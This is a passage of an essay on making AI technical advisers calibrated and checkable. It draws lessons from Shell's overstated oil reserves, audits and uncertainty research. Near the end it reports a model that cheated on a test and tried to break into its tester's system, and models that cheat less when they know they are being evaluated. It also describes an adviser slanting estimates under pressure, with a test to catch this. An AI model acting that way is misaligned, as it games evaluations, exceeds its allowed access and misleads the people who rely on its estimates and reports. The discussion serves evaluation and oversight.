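| 1999 | 56% | −5% |
| 2000 | 69% | 50% |
| 2001 | 74% | 97% |
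| 2002 | 117% | 121% |

Over the five years, the ratio fell from 100% to about 80%. The corrected figures for 2001 and 2002 are higher than the reported ones because the overstatement peaked at 4.84 billion barrels in 2000 and then shrank slightly. Anyone who checked only the reserves added in 2002 would have found little wrong, even though almost a quarter of the total was unsound.

### Doubtful barrels that stayed on the books

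Gorgon, a huge gas field off Australia, shows how hard it was to remove an old entry. Shell booked more than 550 million barrels of proved reserves there in 1997, when it had no contract to sell the gas, no firm development plan and no final investment decision. Its partners in the field had booked none. In 1999, new technical work suggested that Gorgon held even more gas, but Shell didn't add it because there was no market. Shell kept the original 550 million barrels on its books, even though there was no market for that gas either.

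In 2000, managers discussed removing Gorgon gradually and using new bookings from another gas field to hide the drop in reserves. The new bookings never came, so Gorgon stayed. By September 2002, the official who coordinated Shell's reserves reporting had concluded that it should stay unless it became "absolutely clear" that development would not happen within a reasonable time. This reversed the burden of proof, since the rule required reasonable certainty that the gas would be produced. Three months later, staff were calling the booking "dodgy", but Shell didn't withdraw it until 2004.

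Shell encouraged this in its written guidelines, telling staff to "exert caution" in removing reserves so that the total would not fluctuate. An estimator could therefore add barrels on weak evidence but needed strong evidence to remove them.

In Nigeria, Shell could count only the oil it would produce before its licences expired, so the proved figure depended on a forecast of rapidly rising production. Internal critics warned management in a January 2000 presentation that more than 600 million barrels might depend on unrealistic forecasts that looked "reverse engineered" to support the reserves. Management stopped further bookings in that part of the business but left the existing ones in place. The critics also put the 1999 replacement ratio at 37%, while management insisted on 56%. The corrected figure was −5%, so even the critics had been far too optimistic.

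In Oman, Shell used the 1998 rule to add 251 million barrels to its reserves at the end of 2000, a few months before production began to fall steeply. The local company withdrew its long-term business plan and, with Shell's encouragement, supported its proved reserves with an "aspirational" forecast instead. Shell eventually removed 393 million barrels from its Oman reserves, including 249 million that were not tied to any identified project.

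Senior executives knew about many of these doubts. In February 2002, they received a note listing about 1 billion barrels in projects that might never go ahead and another 1.3 billion that Shell might not produce before its licences expired. The note didn't recommend removing any of these barrels from the reserves. That October, the head of exploration and production wrote to the chairman that he was "sick and tired about arguing about the hard facts".

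In the summer of 2003, Shell staff argued that gas the company burned on its own sites, which it had never counted, would roughly offset the barrels at risk. The audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts, received a paper with this argument for its meeting on 21 October. The day before the meeting, the head of exploration and production learned that the offset was probably about 300 million barrels, not 1 billion, but nobody told the committee.

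### One part-time auditor

Shell had an internal reserves auditor throughout this period. He was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, with no staff, and covered the company's operations worldwide. He visited a handful of local units each year, so at least four years passed between visits to any one unit. He had hardly any training in auditing or in the SEC's rules, and no power to enforce them. He reported to the managers of exploration and production, whose reserves he was auditing.

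From January 1999 until September 2003, the auditor didn't rate a single unit "unsatisfactory". If he rated five units a year, he wrote about 23 reports in that time. If one unit in five had deserved the lowest rating, a reliable auditor would have had a 0.6% chance of finding none. The long run of passes should have led someone to check his work.

He also took part in the decisions he was supposed to review. The SEC found that he sometimes let reserves stay booked because he was more "bullish" about a project than the local managers. At other times, he advised managers to submit development plans they would probably never carry out, solely to support a booking.

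The auditor did warn about the Nigerian forecasts in his February 2000 report, and he repeated the warning in each of his next two annual reports, but management removed no reserves. A more independent auditor might have found more, but that would have achieved little unless someone had to act on the findings.

Another problem with Shell's audits was that, until 2004, the auditor gave as much weight to whether units followed Shell's own guidelines as to whether they followed the SEC's rules. A unit could comply fully with the guidelines and still report reserves that weren't proved.

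The 10% tolerance alone probably would not have caught the problem early. Ten percent of Shell's proved reserves was about 1.9 billion barrels, more than three times the Gorgon booking. An auditor would have had to object that Gorgon was in the wrong class, not that it changed the total too much.

### Penalties and repairs

Shell paid a $120 million civil penalty in the United States and £17 million to the British financial regulator, according to the SEC's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and the "Shell" Transport and Trading Company, P.L.C* (2004). It also agreed to spend $5 million on a compliance programme. The chairman and the head of exploration and production resigned at the boards' request in March 2004, and the chief financial officer stepped aside in April.

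Shell's changes addressed most of the weaknesses. The company gave the auditor more resources, arranged for outside experts to take part regularly, and planned an audit of every major unit each year. The auditor would report through the company's general internal audit department, with direct access to the audit committee. Shell moved reserves reporting from its planning staff to its technical staff, and had engineers from other units challenge each region's decisions. It also rewrote its guidelines to match the SEC's rules.

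### Do outside audits prevent large revisions?

After the first announcement, Shell hired an independent engineering firm to help review its reserves. The firm helped find barrels that the company's first correction had missed, which led to further withdrawals in March and April 2004. But by then Shell wanted to find them, and an outside firm hired in 1999 by managers anxious about the replacement ratio might have had a narrower assignment and less access.

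Other outsiders seem to have been less useful. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, cites a class action complaint alleging that Shell's financial auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers and KPMG, received several memos about serious problems with the reserves and still approved the accounts. The allegation is at least plausible, because accountants aren't trained to judge whether a gas field has a market or whether a fault is sealed.

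Testimony to the House Financial Services Committee suggested that the United States might need to require external audits of reserves estimation. According to the testimony, managers have conflicts of interest because the way they classify reserves can affect both the accounts and their own bonuses. Canada already requires companies to involve an independent evaluator or auditor. But evaluators have little reason to resist a client if they are unlikely to be sued.

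Researchers could test whether external audits work by comparing later revisions at companies with and without them. They would have to remove revisions caused by changes in oil prices, which don't reflect the estimator's work. They would also need to account for selection, because careful companies may be more likely to hire an auditor, and lenders may insist on audits for the riskiest borrowers. A new law requiring audits would allow a better test, because it would apply to companies that hadn't chosen them. The Shell case shows how an audit can fail, but we can't infer from one company how often audits succeed.

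### What an AI adviser should leave for a reviewer

Under the 2019 standards, a reserves report should define important terms and state the methods, data sources, costs, prices and agreements behind the estimate. Ryder Scott's auditors also check whether there are enough working papers to support the reported figure. An AI adviser can produce all of this with almost no effort, and software can save much of it automatically.

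| Item to keep | In the example field | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Question, date and conditions | Total production from the eight-well plan, data to 1 June, oil at $70 | Check that the answer fits the question |
| Source of each measurement | Porosity of 20% from the log of the second well, with the depths | Open the log and read the value |
| Assumptions with no source in the files | Recovery factor of 30%, from the model's general knowledge | Replace it with a better figure |
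| Scenarios, including rejected ones | Fault open 60%, sealed 40% | Add one that is missing |
| Program and inputs | The simulation, with its random seed | Rerun it and get the same range |
| Model version and all earlier attempts | Four previous answers to the same question | See whether someone kept only the highest |

The third row is probably the most useful. Suppose a reviewer finds that 30% recovery is typical of fields where the company pumps in water to push out the oil, but the plan for this field doesn't include injecting water. If 20% is more realistic in every scenario, the range shrinks by a third, from 5.2–51 million barrels to about 3.5–34 million. The reviewer can make that correction in a minute without redoing the rest of the estimate.

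The last row is meant to prevent a less obvious form of Shell's mistake, which was to choose between methods partly by their effect on the answer. If an adviser's best estimates have a standard deviation of 20% across attempts, the highest of five will be about 23% above the average. A user who saves only that attempt will have an optimistic estimate, but the record supporting it will show no flaws.

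Records also let people compare what a company tells different audiences. In the New Mexico case, the oil company Empire claimed that Goodnight Midstream's underground saltwater disposal wells threatened 270 million barrels or more of recoverable oil in the same rock. Goodnight asked for Empire's reserves reports, arguing that they would show where independent evaluators had placed the oil and what data the evaluators had used, and that several years of reports would be more informative than one. The commission's chairman had refused the request because he thought the reports concerned Empire's finances. An AI adviser's saved answers would similarly show if it had given a lender and a regulator different figures for the same field.

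### Is the model's own explanation reliable?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not serve as working papers for a reviewer because it can be a poor guide to the answer. For example, models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave definite answers.

In Nigeria, people at Shell seem to have chosen the reserves figure first and then written a production forecast to support it. An AI model can similarly start from a familiar number and then produce a calculation that arrives at it.

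A reviewer can still check such a calculation. If the porosity matches the well log, the recovery factor suits the plan and the program gives the stated range, it doesn't matter much whether the model produced the range before running the calculation. The same is true of a human estimator, whose thoughts an auditor can't read either. It is safer to rely on the software's record of the files the model opened and the programs it ran than on the model's own description of what it did.

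But checking each step won't reveal why the adviser chose one defensible input over another. An adviser that knows what the user hopes to hear could pick a slightly generous value for every term in the volumetric formula. Each value would pass the check, but together they would make the estimate much too high.

A company can test for this without relying on the adviser's explanation. It could ask the adviser for the same estimate 50 times, and another 50 times with an added remark that management will approve the project only if the field holds 30 million barrels. The remark contains no geological information, so the two sets of answers should have the same average. If the second set is higher, the adviser is responding to pressure, even if it justifies the estimate by citing porosity.

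### A second model or a human expert

Using a second model as the reviewer is inexpensive, but it may share the first model's mistakes. In the earlier example, two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second model accepts 44% of the false claims that the first accepted, whereas an independent reviewer would accept only 20%.

A second model is likely to do best when the criterion is clear and the right response is known, as when a model marked the answers in Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark. A reviewer of the example field has neither, and the most serious error may be a scenario missing from the answer. The second model should probably get narrow jobs, such as comparing every quoted number with its source or checking that the program draws a shared recovery factor only once, so that people can spend their time on the geology.

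If an AI adviser misread the seismic image in Bond and colleagues' experiment, most experienced geologists who looked at the image alone would have misread it too. They might do better with a written interpretation to criticise, or they might simply accept it, since reviewers can become attached to the model in a fluent report. It could help if the expert wrote down a range and a list of scenarios before opening the adviser's answer, as it could with a human auditor.

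Speed is another problem, because an AI adviser could easily produce more reports in a week than Shell's auditor read in a year. If 20 of 1,000 answers contain serious errors, an expert who checks 100 at random will see only two of them on average. Reserves auditors handle this by starting with the largest fields. An engineering office could likewise send an expert every answer that supports a large investment, and check a random sample of the rest to estimate how often they are wrong.

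The office can also test its reviewers by planting mistakes. Suppose it inserts 20 errors into a batch of reports, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones. The reviewer caught 60% of the planted errors, so there were probably about 10 real errors, of which 4 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A missing scenario is probably harder to find, so 4 is likely an underestimate. The test would still quickly expose a reviewer who passes everything.

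Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens when the reviewer objects. A simple rule would bar anyone from using the adviser's figure until someone corrects it or a named person explains in writing why the objection is wrong. Shell had no such rule when its auditor wrote his warning about Nigeria three times.

### Who audits the developers

A company that uses an AI adviser can check the adviser's answers, but it usually can't see how the developer trained or tested the model. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

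The reserves standards suggest some questions to ask about such audits. One is whether the auditor owns shares in the developer, sells it other services or depends on it for future work. Another is what standard the auditor applies. If it is a safety policy the developer wrote for itself, the auditor could repeat the mistake made at Shell, where units passed by following guidelines that were too lenient. It also matters whether the auditor may publish an objection or only send it to the managers responsible.

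An engineer would learn little about a particular answer from even a strict audit of the developer. Such an audit would resemble the first option on Ryder Scott's list, in which the reviewer comments on procedures but gives no opinion on quantities. A developer could pass the audit every year while its model's answers still rested on the assumption that the fault in the example field is open.

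## Writing the answer for someone who must decide

A manager has to decide whether to fund the eight-well plan for the example field, and asks an AI adviser how much oil the plan would produce. The adviser has the two well logs, the short well tests and the seismic survey. It has to write an answer that the manager can read in a minute and a reviewer can check in detail later.

### Three answers to one question

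A fluent adviser might reply:

> The field should produce about 28 million barrels. Both wells found good sandstone, with an average porosity of 20% and an oil saturation of 75%, and the seismic survey shows the sandstone extending across the structure. With eight wells, a recovery factor of 30% is realistic. These figures strongly support development.

The arithmetic is correct and nothing in the reply is absurd, but it doesn't mention the fault. The estimate of 28 million barrels is the best estimate if the fault is open. With the 40% chance of a sealed fault used earlier, the field has only about a 31% chance of producing at least that much. The manager also can't tell that the porosity came from a log and the recovery factor from the adviser's general knowledge.

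An adviser that wants to avoid being wrong might reply:

> It is difficult to say how much oil this field will produce. Production will depend on reservoir quality, connectivity and operating conditions, and could differ significantly from any estimate. A qualified reservoir engineer should review the data before you decide.

Anyone could send this reply about any oil field without opening the files. No outcome could prove it wrong, so nobody could check its calibration. The manager still needs a number and will probably get one from somebody less careful.

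A better report would give the quantity, date and conditions, separate what was measured from what was assumed, and set out the rival explanations. It would then give low, best and high figures, the adviser's record on similar questions, and the observation that would change the answer most. All of this fits into about 160 words:

> This estimate is for total production from the eight-well plan, using data to 1 June and oil at $70 a barrel. The company has not approved the plan, so this is not a reserves figure. Porosity and oil saturation come from the well logs. I inferred the area from the seismic survey and assumed 30% recovery, based on similar fields. In my judgement, there is a 40% chance that the fault between the wells blocks flow. My best estimate is 28 million barrels (80% range 12 to 62) if oil can cross the fault, and 8 million (4 to 18) if it can't. Overall, my simulation gives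 a 90% chance of at least 5 million barrels, a 50% chance of at least 18 million and a 10% chance of at least 51 million. I have no track record on similar fields, so these percentages are untested. A longer well test would change this estimate most, because it would show whether the fault blocks flow.

A manager who knows something about the fault can now use that knowledge without asking the adviser to redo the estimate. For example, if a neighbouring company has found that faults in this sandstone usually leak, the manager can give more weight to the figures for an open fault.

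### Which parts have evidence behind them

Most of the parts come from reserves estimation, but some of them have much better support than others.

| Part of the report | Standing in reserves estimation | Evidence for AI advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity, date and conditions | PRMS requires them | Indirect, from tests with false premises or missing facts |
| Measurements and assumptions | Auditors look for them | Indirect, from a study of how readers use sources |
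| Rival explanations | Some companies list them, but few publish the results | Tests on puzzles with known answers |
| Low, best and high figures | Standard, though too narrow in Norway | Models' ranges are usually too narrow as well |
| Track record | Rare, though corrections based on it improved Norwegian forecasts | Past misses brought coverage close to target in two tests |
| Most useful next observation | A separate calculation, not part of a standard estimate | None |

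Nobody has tested the six parts together, so the format as a whole is a proposal.

The track record line is the easiest to get wrong. A useful version would be "On 40 earlier fields with three wells or fewer, my 80% ranges contained the outcome 26 times." A record on easier questions could mislead the manager. In Qin and Andriushchenko's news-forecasting test, models' 90% ranges contained about 86% of the answers when a model needed one round of searching, but only 65% when it needed five, probably because harder questions take more searching. If there is no comparable record, the report should say so.

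### Would one more well change the decision?

A measurement can make an estimate much more precise and still be worth nothing to the person paying for it. Bratvold, Bickel and Lohne (2009), in *Value of Information in the Oil and Gas Industry*, explain that reducing uncertainty has no value in itself. The value comes from the chance that the company will choose differently once it sees the result:

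**Value of a measurement = expected profit if the company can see the result first − expected profit if it can't**

Suppose the eight-well plan makes an average of $400 million if the fault is open and loses an average of $300 million if it is sealed. With a 40% chance of a sealed fault, the expected profit is $120 million (0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 300), so the company should go ahead. If a test could show for certain whether the fault is sealed, the company could cancel the plan if it is. The expected profit would then rise to $240 million (0.6 × 400), making the test worth $120 million.

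Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a long well test gives the right answer 85% of the time, whether the fault is open or sealed. It will indicate an open fault 57% of the time, and the company will then go ahead. That 57% is made up of 51% where the fault is open and 6% where it is sealed. The expected profit is $186 million (0.51 × 400 − 0.06 × 300), so the test is worth $66 million before subtracting its cost and the cost of the delay.

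If the test is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the company would go ahead whatever the result. Even after a result that indicates a sealed fault, there would be a 50% chance that the fault is open, and the plan would still make an average of $50 million. With these figures, a test has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to be worth anything.

A third well at the edge of the field might narrow the range more than a longer test of the existing wells, because rock volume is the largest uncertainty if the fault is open. But if the company would drill the same eight wells for any plausible volume, the third well has no value for this decision. An adviser that ranks measurements by how much they narrow the range could recommend the wrong one.

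The same arithmetic shows how accurate the adviser's 40% needs to be. The plan breaks even when the chance of a sealed fault is 57% (400 ÷ 700). If one geologist says 30% and another says 50%, they don't need to settle the difference, because both should approve the plan. If they say 50% and 65%, the decision depends on who is closer to the truth, and the long test is probably worth its price.

An adviser usually won't know the company's profits, but it can still add a sentence such as "The longer test is worth considering only if learning that the fault is sealed would make you cancel or redesign the plan." The manager doesn't need a calculation to judge whether it would.

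### Foundations on three boreholes

The format should also work outside the oil industry. Suppose an engineer wants to put a 60-metre-long warehouse on shallow concrete footings. Three boreholes showed stiff clay, and laboratory tests measured strengths of 60, 75 and 90 kilopascals. The engineer asks an AI adviser whether the ground is strong enough.

Much of the report also applies here. The adviser should state the load and the depth of the footings. It should also give the date of the boreholes, because groundwater can rise in winter and weaken some soils. It should separate the three measured strengths from its assumptions about the clay between them. It can also build a track record faster than a reserves estimator can, since surveyors can measure how far a building sinks during construction and in the years after.

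It can even give an honest percentage for the average strength of the clay. The three results have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15. If they are a random sample from one kind of clay whose strength follows a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that a limit calculated in this way will be below the true average:

**75 − 2.92 × 15 ÷ √3 ≈ 50 kilopascals**

The multiplier of 2.92 is large because three results give little information about how much the clay varies. The resulting cautious figure resembles proved reserves. The 2004 version of Eurocode 7, the European standard for ground design, called for a "cautious estimate" of ground properties. If engineers use statistics, the chance that a worse value governs the design should be no more than 5%.

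The low figure matters even more here than in an oil field. An oil company sells the field's total, so good rock at one end makes up for poor rock at the other. But if one end of a warehouse sinks, the walls can crack no matter how strong the clay is under the other end.

The calculation assumes that all the ground is the same kind of clay. Suppose an old stream channel, five metres wide and filled with soft peat, runs under the building from one long side to the other. A borehole at a random position has a one-in-twelve chance of hitting it. The chance that all three miss is 77% (11/12 cubed), so finding no peat in three boreholes is weak evidence that there is none.

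The engineer needs to know something else, which is the chance that a channel exists. That depends almost entirely on how likely a channel was before anyone drilled:

| Chance of a channel before drilling | Chance after three boreholes miss it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16% |
| 2% | 1.5% |

Records from hundreds of nearby building sites could supply the starting figure. Without anything like that, an adviser that writes "5%" has made the number up, and the three boreholes do almost nothing to correct it. It should write something like this instead:

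> Three boreholes would probably miss a narrow channel of soft ground. I have no basis for a percentage chance that one exists. I would check old maps for a stream, or probe the ground every five metres along the building, before choosing shallow footings.

The 40% chance of a sealed fault was also a judgement, but more evidence supported it. The seismic image showed a disturbance at a particular place, and geologists have studied many other faults. The manager also had to accept or reject a plan whose profit depended on the odds. The warehouse engineer may be able to avoid relying on the odds, for example by using piles that reach firm clay below any likely channel. The engineer could also use the observational method, which Ralph Peck described in a 1969 lecture. In this method, the engineer designs for the most probable conditions, decides in advance what to do if the ground turns out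 to be worse, and watches for signs of that as work proceeds.

One more randomly placed borehole would only reduce the chance of missing the channel from 77% to 71%. Twelve shallow probes, one every five metres, would find it. But if the design already uses long enough piles, the probes might not change anything.

### How readers respond to stated doubt

An adviser could include all of this in its report and still leave the manager with the wrong impression. Researchers have started to measure how people interpret the uncertainty AI systems express, though mostly with general-knowledge, medical or game questions and not with engineers.

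Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers that language models gave to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

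This is awkward for a six-part report, because it is longer than the fluent answer it would replace. A manager might trust it for its length and thoroughness and pay little attention to the 40%. But the content of the extra words seems to matter. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong, but sources made them rely less on wrong answers. The report should therefore explain where each number came from and leave out general arguments that the estimate is sound.

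People can make better decisions when a system says it is unsure. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

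Expressing more doubt isn't always better. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a language model. People who got moderately uncertain advice trusted it more and played better than people who got very confident or very doubtful advice. A word game is very different from an oil field, but the result is another reason to avoid vague hedges.

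These studies tested words, which readers can misinterpret. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and defines other phrases similarly. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested such phrases in 24 countries for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared beside the words.

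Publishing definitions elsewhere is therefore not enough. The Society of Petroleum Engineers also gives some ordinary words fixed meanings in PRMS, where "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" permission. Estimators can learn these meanings from the opening pages, but a manager reading an AI adviser's answer won't look up what the adviser means by "likely". Giving a probability, such as "a 40% chance", avoids the problem.

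None of the studies compares a fluently stated figure, a vague hedge and a full report as answers to a technical question that leads to a decision. A company could make that comparison using old fields, by giving each version to different engineers and comparing the profits their decisions would have made.

### What developers tell their models

An AI adviser might not give percentages unless someone asks for them. OpenAI's Model Spec is the public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty in conversational language such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly requested them.

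Models could still give rough ranges. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "100-150" is acceptable under the document, but 127 is a violation because nobody knows the number that precisely.

OpenAI also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that an answer should express uncertainty whenever the uncertainty "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This is close to the test for whether to drill one more well. Under this rule, an adviser on the example field would mention the fault, because it could change the decision, but would not need to list small uncertainties about the porosity.

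One of the document's examples includes all three kinds of answer from the start of this section. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI marks two replies as violations, one that explains the reason confidently and one that calls it "all just speculation". The acceptable answer separates what reports suggest from what might be true, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything.

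The document ranks possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't specify how sure a model must be before it drops the hedge. Suppose the five results are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −2 points. A confident answer then scores better on average than a hedged one only if it has more than an 83% chance of being right. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead of 2, the threshold rises to 98%. The ranking also applies only to answers that are either right or wrong, so it doesn't suit an estimate of 18 million barrels.

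OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October version replaced the old structure with five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

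*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions, reports that models must now distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. An adviser could likewise separate what well logs show from what it infers from them. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, so the advice against percentages may have gone too. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new document similar to the old one in practice, so an engineer who wants percentages should still ask for them.

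*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it to train them. Part of its description of honesty, quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, is that Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", which is a stricter aim than sounding suitably unsure.

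Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. In OpenAI's own tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' published statements about model behaviour, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. These results cover all the rules together, so a model could score well and still express uncertainty badly. A company that wants the six-part report should put the format in its standing instructions and check that the adviser follows it.

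### What if nobody uses the range?

Many managers will skip to the best estimate, and some will complain that "5 to 51 million barrels" is too wide to be informative. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) found that people often preferred a narrow estimate that missed the truth to a very wide one that contained it.

Ignoring a range can also be sensible. The Norwegian companies' low and high figures added almost nothing to their central forecasts, so a manager who ignored them would have lost very little information. AI models' ranges may be more informative. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all their models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, with both width and error measured relative to the true value. Part of that pattern may come from the method, because dividing both by the true value makes both look large when that value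 is small. Before asking managers to rely on its own adviser's ranges, a company can check whether the wide ones go with large errors.

People can use numbers like these to make decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had people play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. People who saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions than people who saw only the forecast, and they trusted the forecast more.

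*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports only a small loss of trust across five experiments with 5,780 people, mostly when uncertainty was expressed in words. This weakens a common argument for hiding a range, which is that readers will lose faith in the source.

Even when the manager needs a single number, for example to order equipment, the range is necessary because the right number depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the company must size its equipment for a certain total production, and each barrel of missing capacity costs twice as much as each barrel of spare capacity. The cheapest size on average is the one with a one-in-three chance of being too small, which is about 26 million barrels for the example field. If spare capacity costs twice as much as missing capacity,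 the cheapest size is about 11 million. An adviser that gave only the best estimate, 18 million, would have left the manager unable to find either size.

The adviser can also put the recommendation first. In the road-salting experiments, advice alone did not improve people's decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty gave the best results. If the manager supplies the profit figures, the report on the example field could open with "I recommend approving the plan unless you think the chance of a sealed fault is above 57%. I think it is 40%."

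## Where the comparison fails

The estimate for the example field concerns a single number. The company will eventually learn roughly what that number was, and an engineer could sign the report. Much AI advice has none of these three advantages, and an AI adviser also has some problems that no reserves estimator has.

### Questions without a number

Low, best and high estimates work well for a quantity of oil, but the answer to many technical questions isn't a quantity. Suppose a pump starts to vibrate and an engineer asks an AI adviser why. The cause might be a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft or bubbles in the liquid. These causes have no order, so they have no median or P90.

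The adviser can still give probabilities, such as 60% for the bearing, 25% for the shaft, 10% for bubbles and 5% for something else. Reserves estimators do the same when they state the chance of finding oil. Nesvold and Bratvold include forecasts of yes-or-no events in their list of forecasts that have scoring rules, and the Brier score extends easily to several causes:

**Score = sum over all causes of (stated probability − outcome)²**

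The outcome is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. If the bearing turns out to be worn, the adviser scores 0.235. An adviser that answered only "the bearing" would score 0 in that case, but 2 if the cause was something else. If the percentages are right, reporting them averages 0.565, while answering only "the bearing" averages 0.8.

Designs are harder to score because many designs can work for the same footbridge. An adviser can predict, for example, what its design will cost and how far the bridge will bend under a full load, and someone can check those predictions later. But a bridge could meet every prediction and still cost twice as much as a better design that nobody considered. Ranges and probabilities can therefore describe how a design will turn out if it is built without showing whether it was a good choice.

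### Answers that nobody checks

Companies can test the original estimate against the oil that a field produces. Later redevelopment makes this test imperfect, which is partly why Bratvold and colleagues used only the first four years of production.

The engineer with the vibrating pump may replace the bearing and realign the shaft on the same afternoon, and never learn which one caused the vibration. Acting on advice can also prevent anyone from checking whether it was right. If the adviser says that the fault in the example field is probably sealed and the company drops the plan, nobody will find out whether the fault was sealed.

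Without outcomes, a company can't build up a track record or use past misses to correct new ranges. The outcomes it does see may also be misleading. Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Users investigate half of the wrong answers, because something broke, but only 5% of the right ones. They will check 50 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so the adviser will seem to be wrong 53% of the time instead of 10%. The bias can also run the other way, because nobody investigates an error that causes no visible problem, such as a foundation built much stronger than it needed to be.

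A company can reduce this problem by choosing some answers at random, before anyone knows how they turned out, and paying to find the truth. For the pump, that means taking the old bearing apart. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen ranges contain the truth, the real coverage is probably between 71% and 87%. But checking is expensive, and some questions can't be answered at any reasonable cost, such as how much oil is in a field that nobody develops.

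### Quick tests that may not resemble the work

AI developers can test a model in an afternoon, so they should be able to improve calibration much faster than oil companies can, provided the tests resemble the work the model will do.

A model may find a way to score well without doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing system. An AI adviser with web access might similarly look up an old field's production when a tester wants it to estimate the total from two wells. Its ranges would then have excellent coverage, but that would be no evidence of how well it could estimate a new field's production.

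*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making test environments similar to real use. For an oil company, that would mean using its own old files, including the messy ones, removing everything dated after the second well, and turning off the AI's web access. The company should also include fields it never developed, if later drilling nearby revealed enough about them. An AI adviser is easier to test this way than the company's senior estimators, because the company can withhold a field's outcome from the AI, while the estimators probably remember it.

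### Weather forecasting as a rival model

Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes much faster than oil companies, partly because forecasters have more data. Nesvold and Bratvold note that a weather forecaster often has tens of thousands of data points, while an oil field has one production curve.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on days when the true chance is 60%. It takes about 84 such forecasts for the 10-point gap to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. A forecaster who makes one a day will have enough in three months. An oil company that opens two fields a year would need 42 years to collect 84 outcomes, and would then have to wait for the last fields to produce.

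Weather forecasting is a better model than reserves estimation for an AI adviser that makes many similar predictions, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or how long a repair will take, and soon learns the results. A company can score every forecast and update how it corrects new ones each week. It has much less need for an auditor, because the results will show which forecasts were bad sooner than a reviewer could.

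However, the cases must keep coming from much the same source, as tomorrow's weather comes from the same atmosphere as today's, and the forecast mustn't change the outcome much. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, but a warning that a pump will fail within a week may lead someone to repair it, and the warning will then look like a false alarm. Reserves estimation is the closer match where cases are rare, outcomes arrive late and the advice changes what people do.

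### A track record that expires

An estimator builds a track record over a career, but developers replace AI models within months, and the next version may behave differently in ways that are hard to predict.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an example from two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The test gave each model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its results very tentative. Still, anyone who had concluded from the older version that the line hardly mattered would have been wrong about the newer one.

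Even a single version may answer the same question differently if the wording changes. Numbers in a request can pull a model's estimate towards them, even if they are irrelevant. *Anchors in the Machine (2025)* describes earlier experiments in which ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different estimates after seeing a high number than after a low one. If the same happened with the example field, mentioning a $90 million budget could raise the estimate in barrels.

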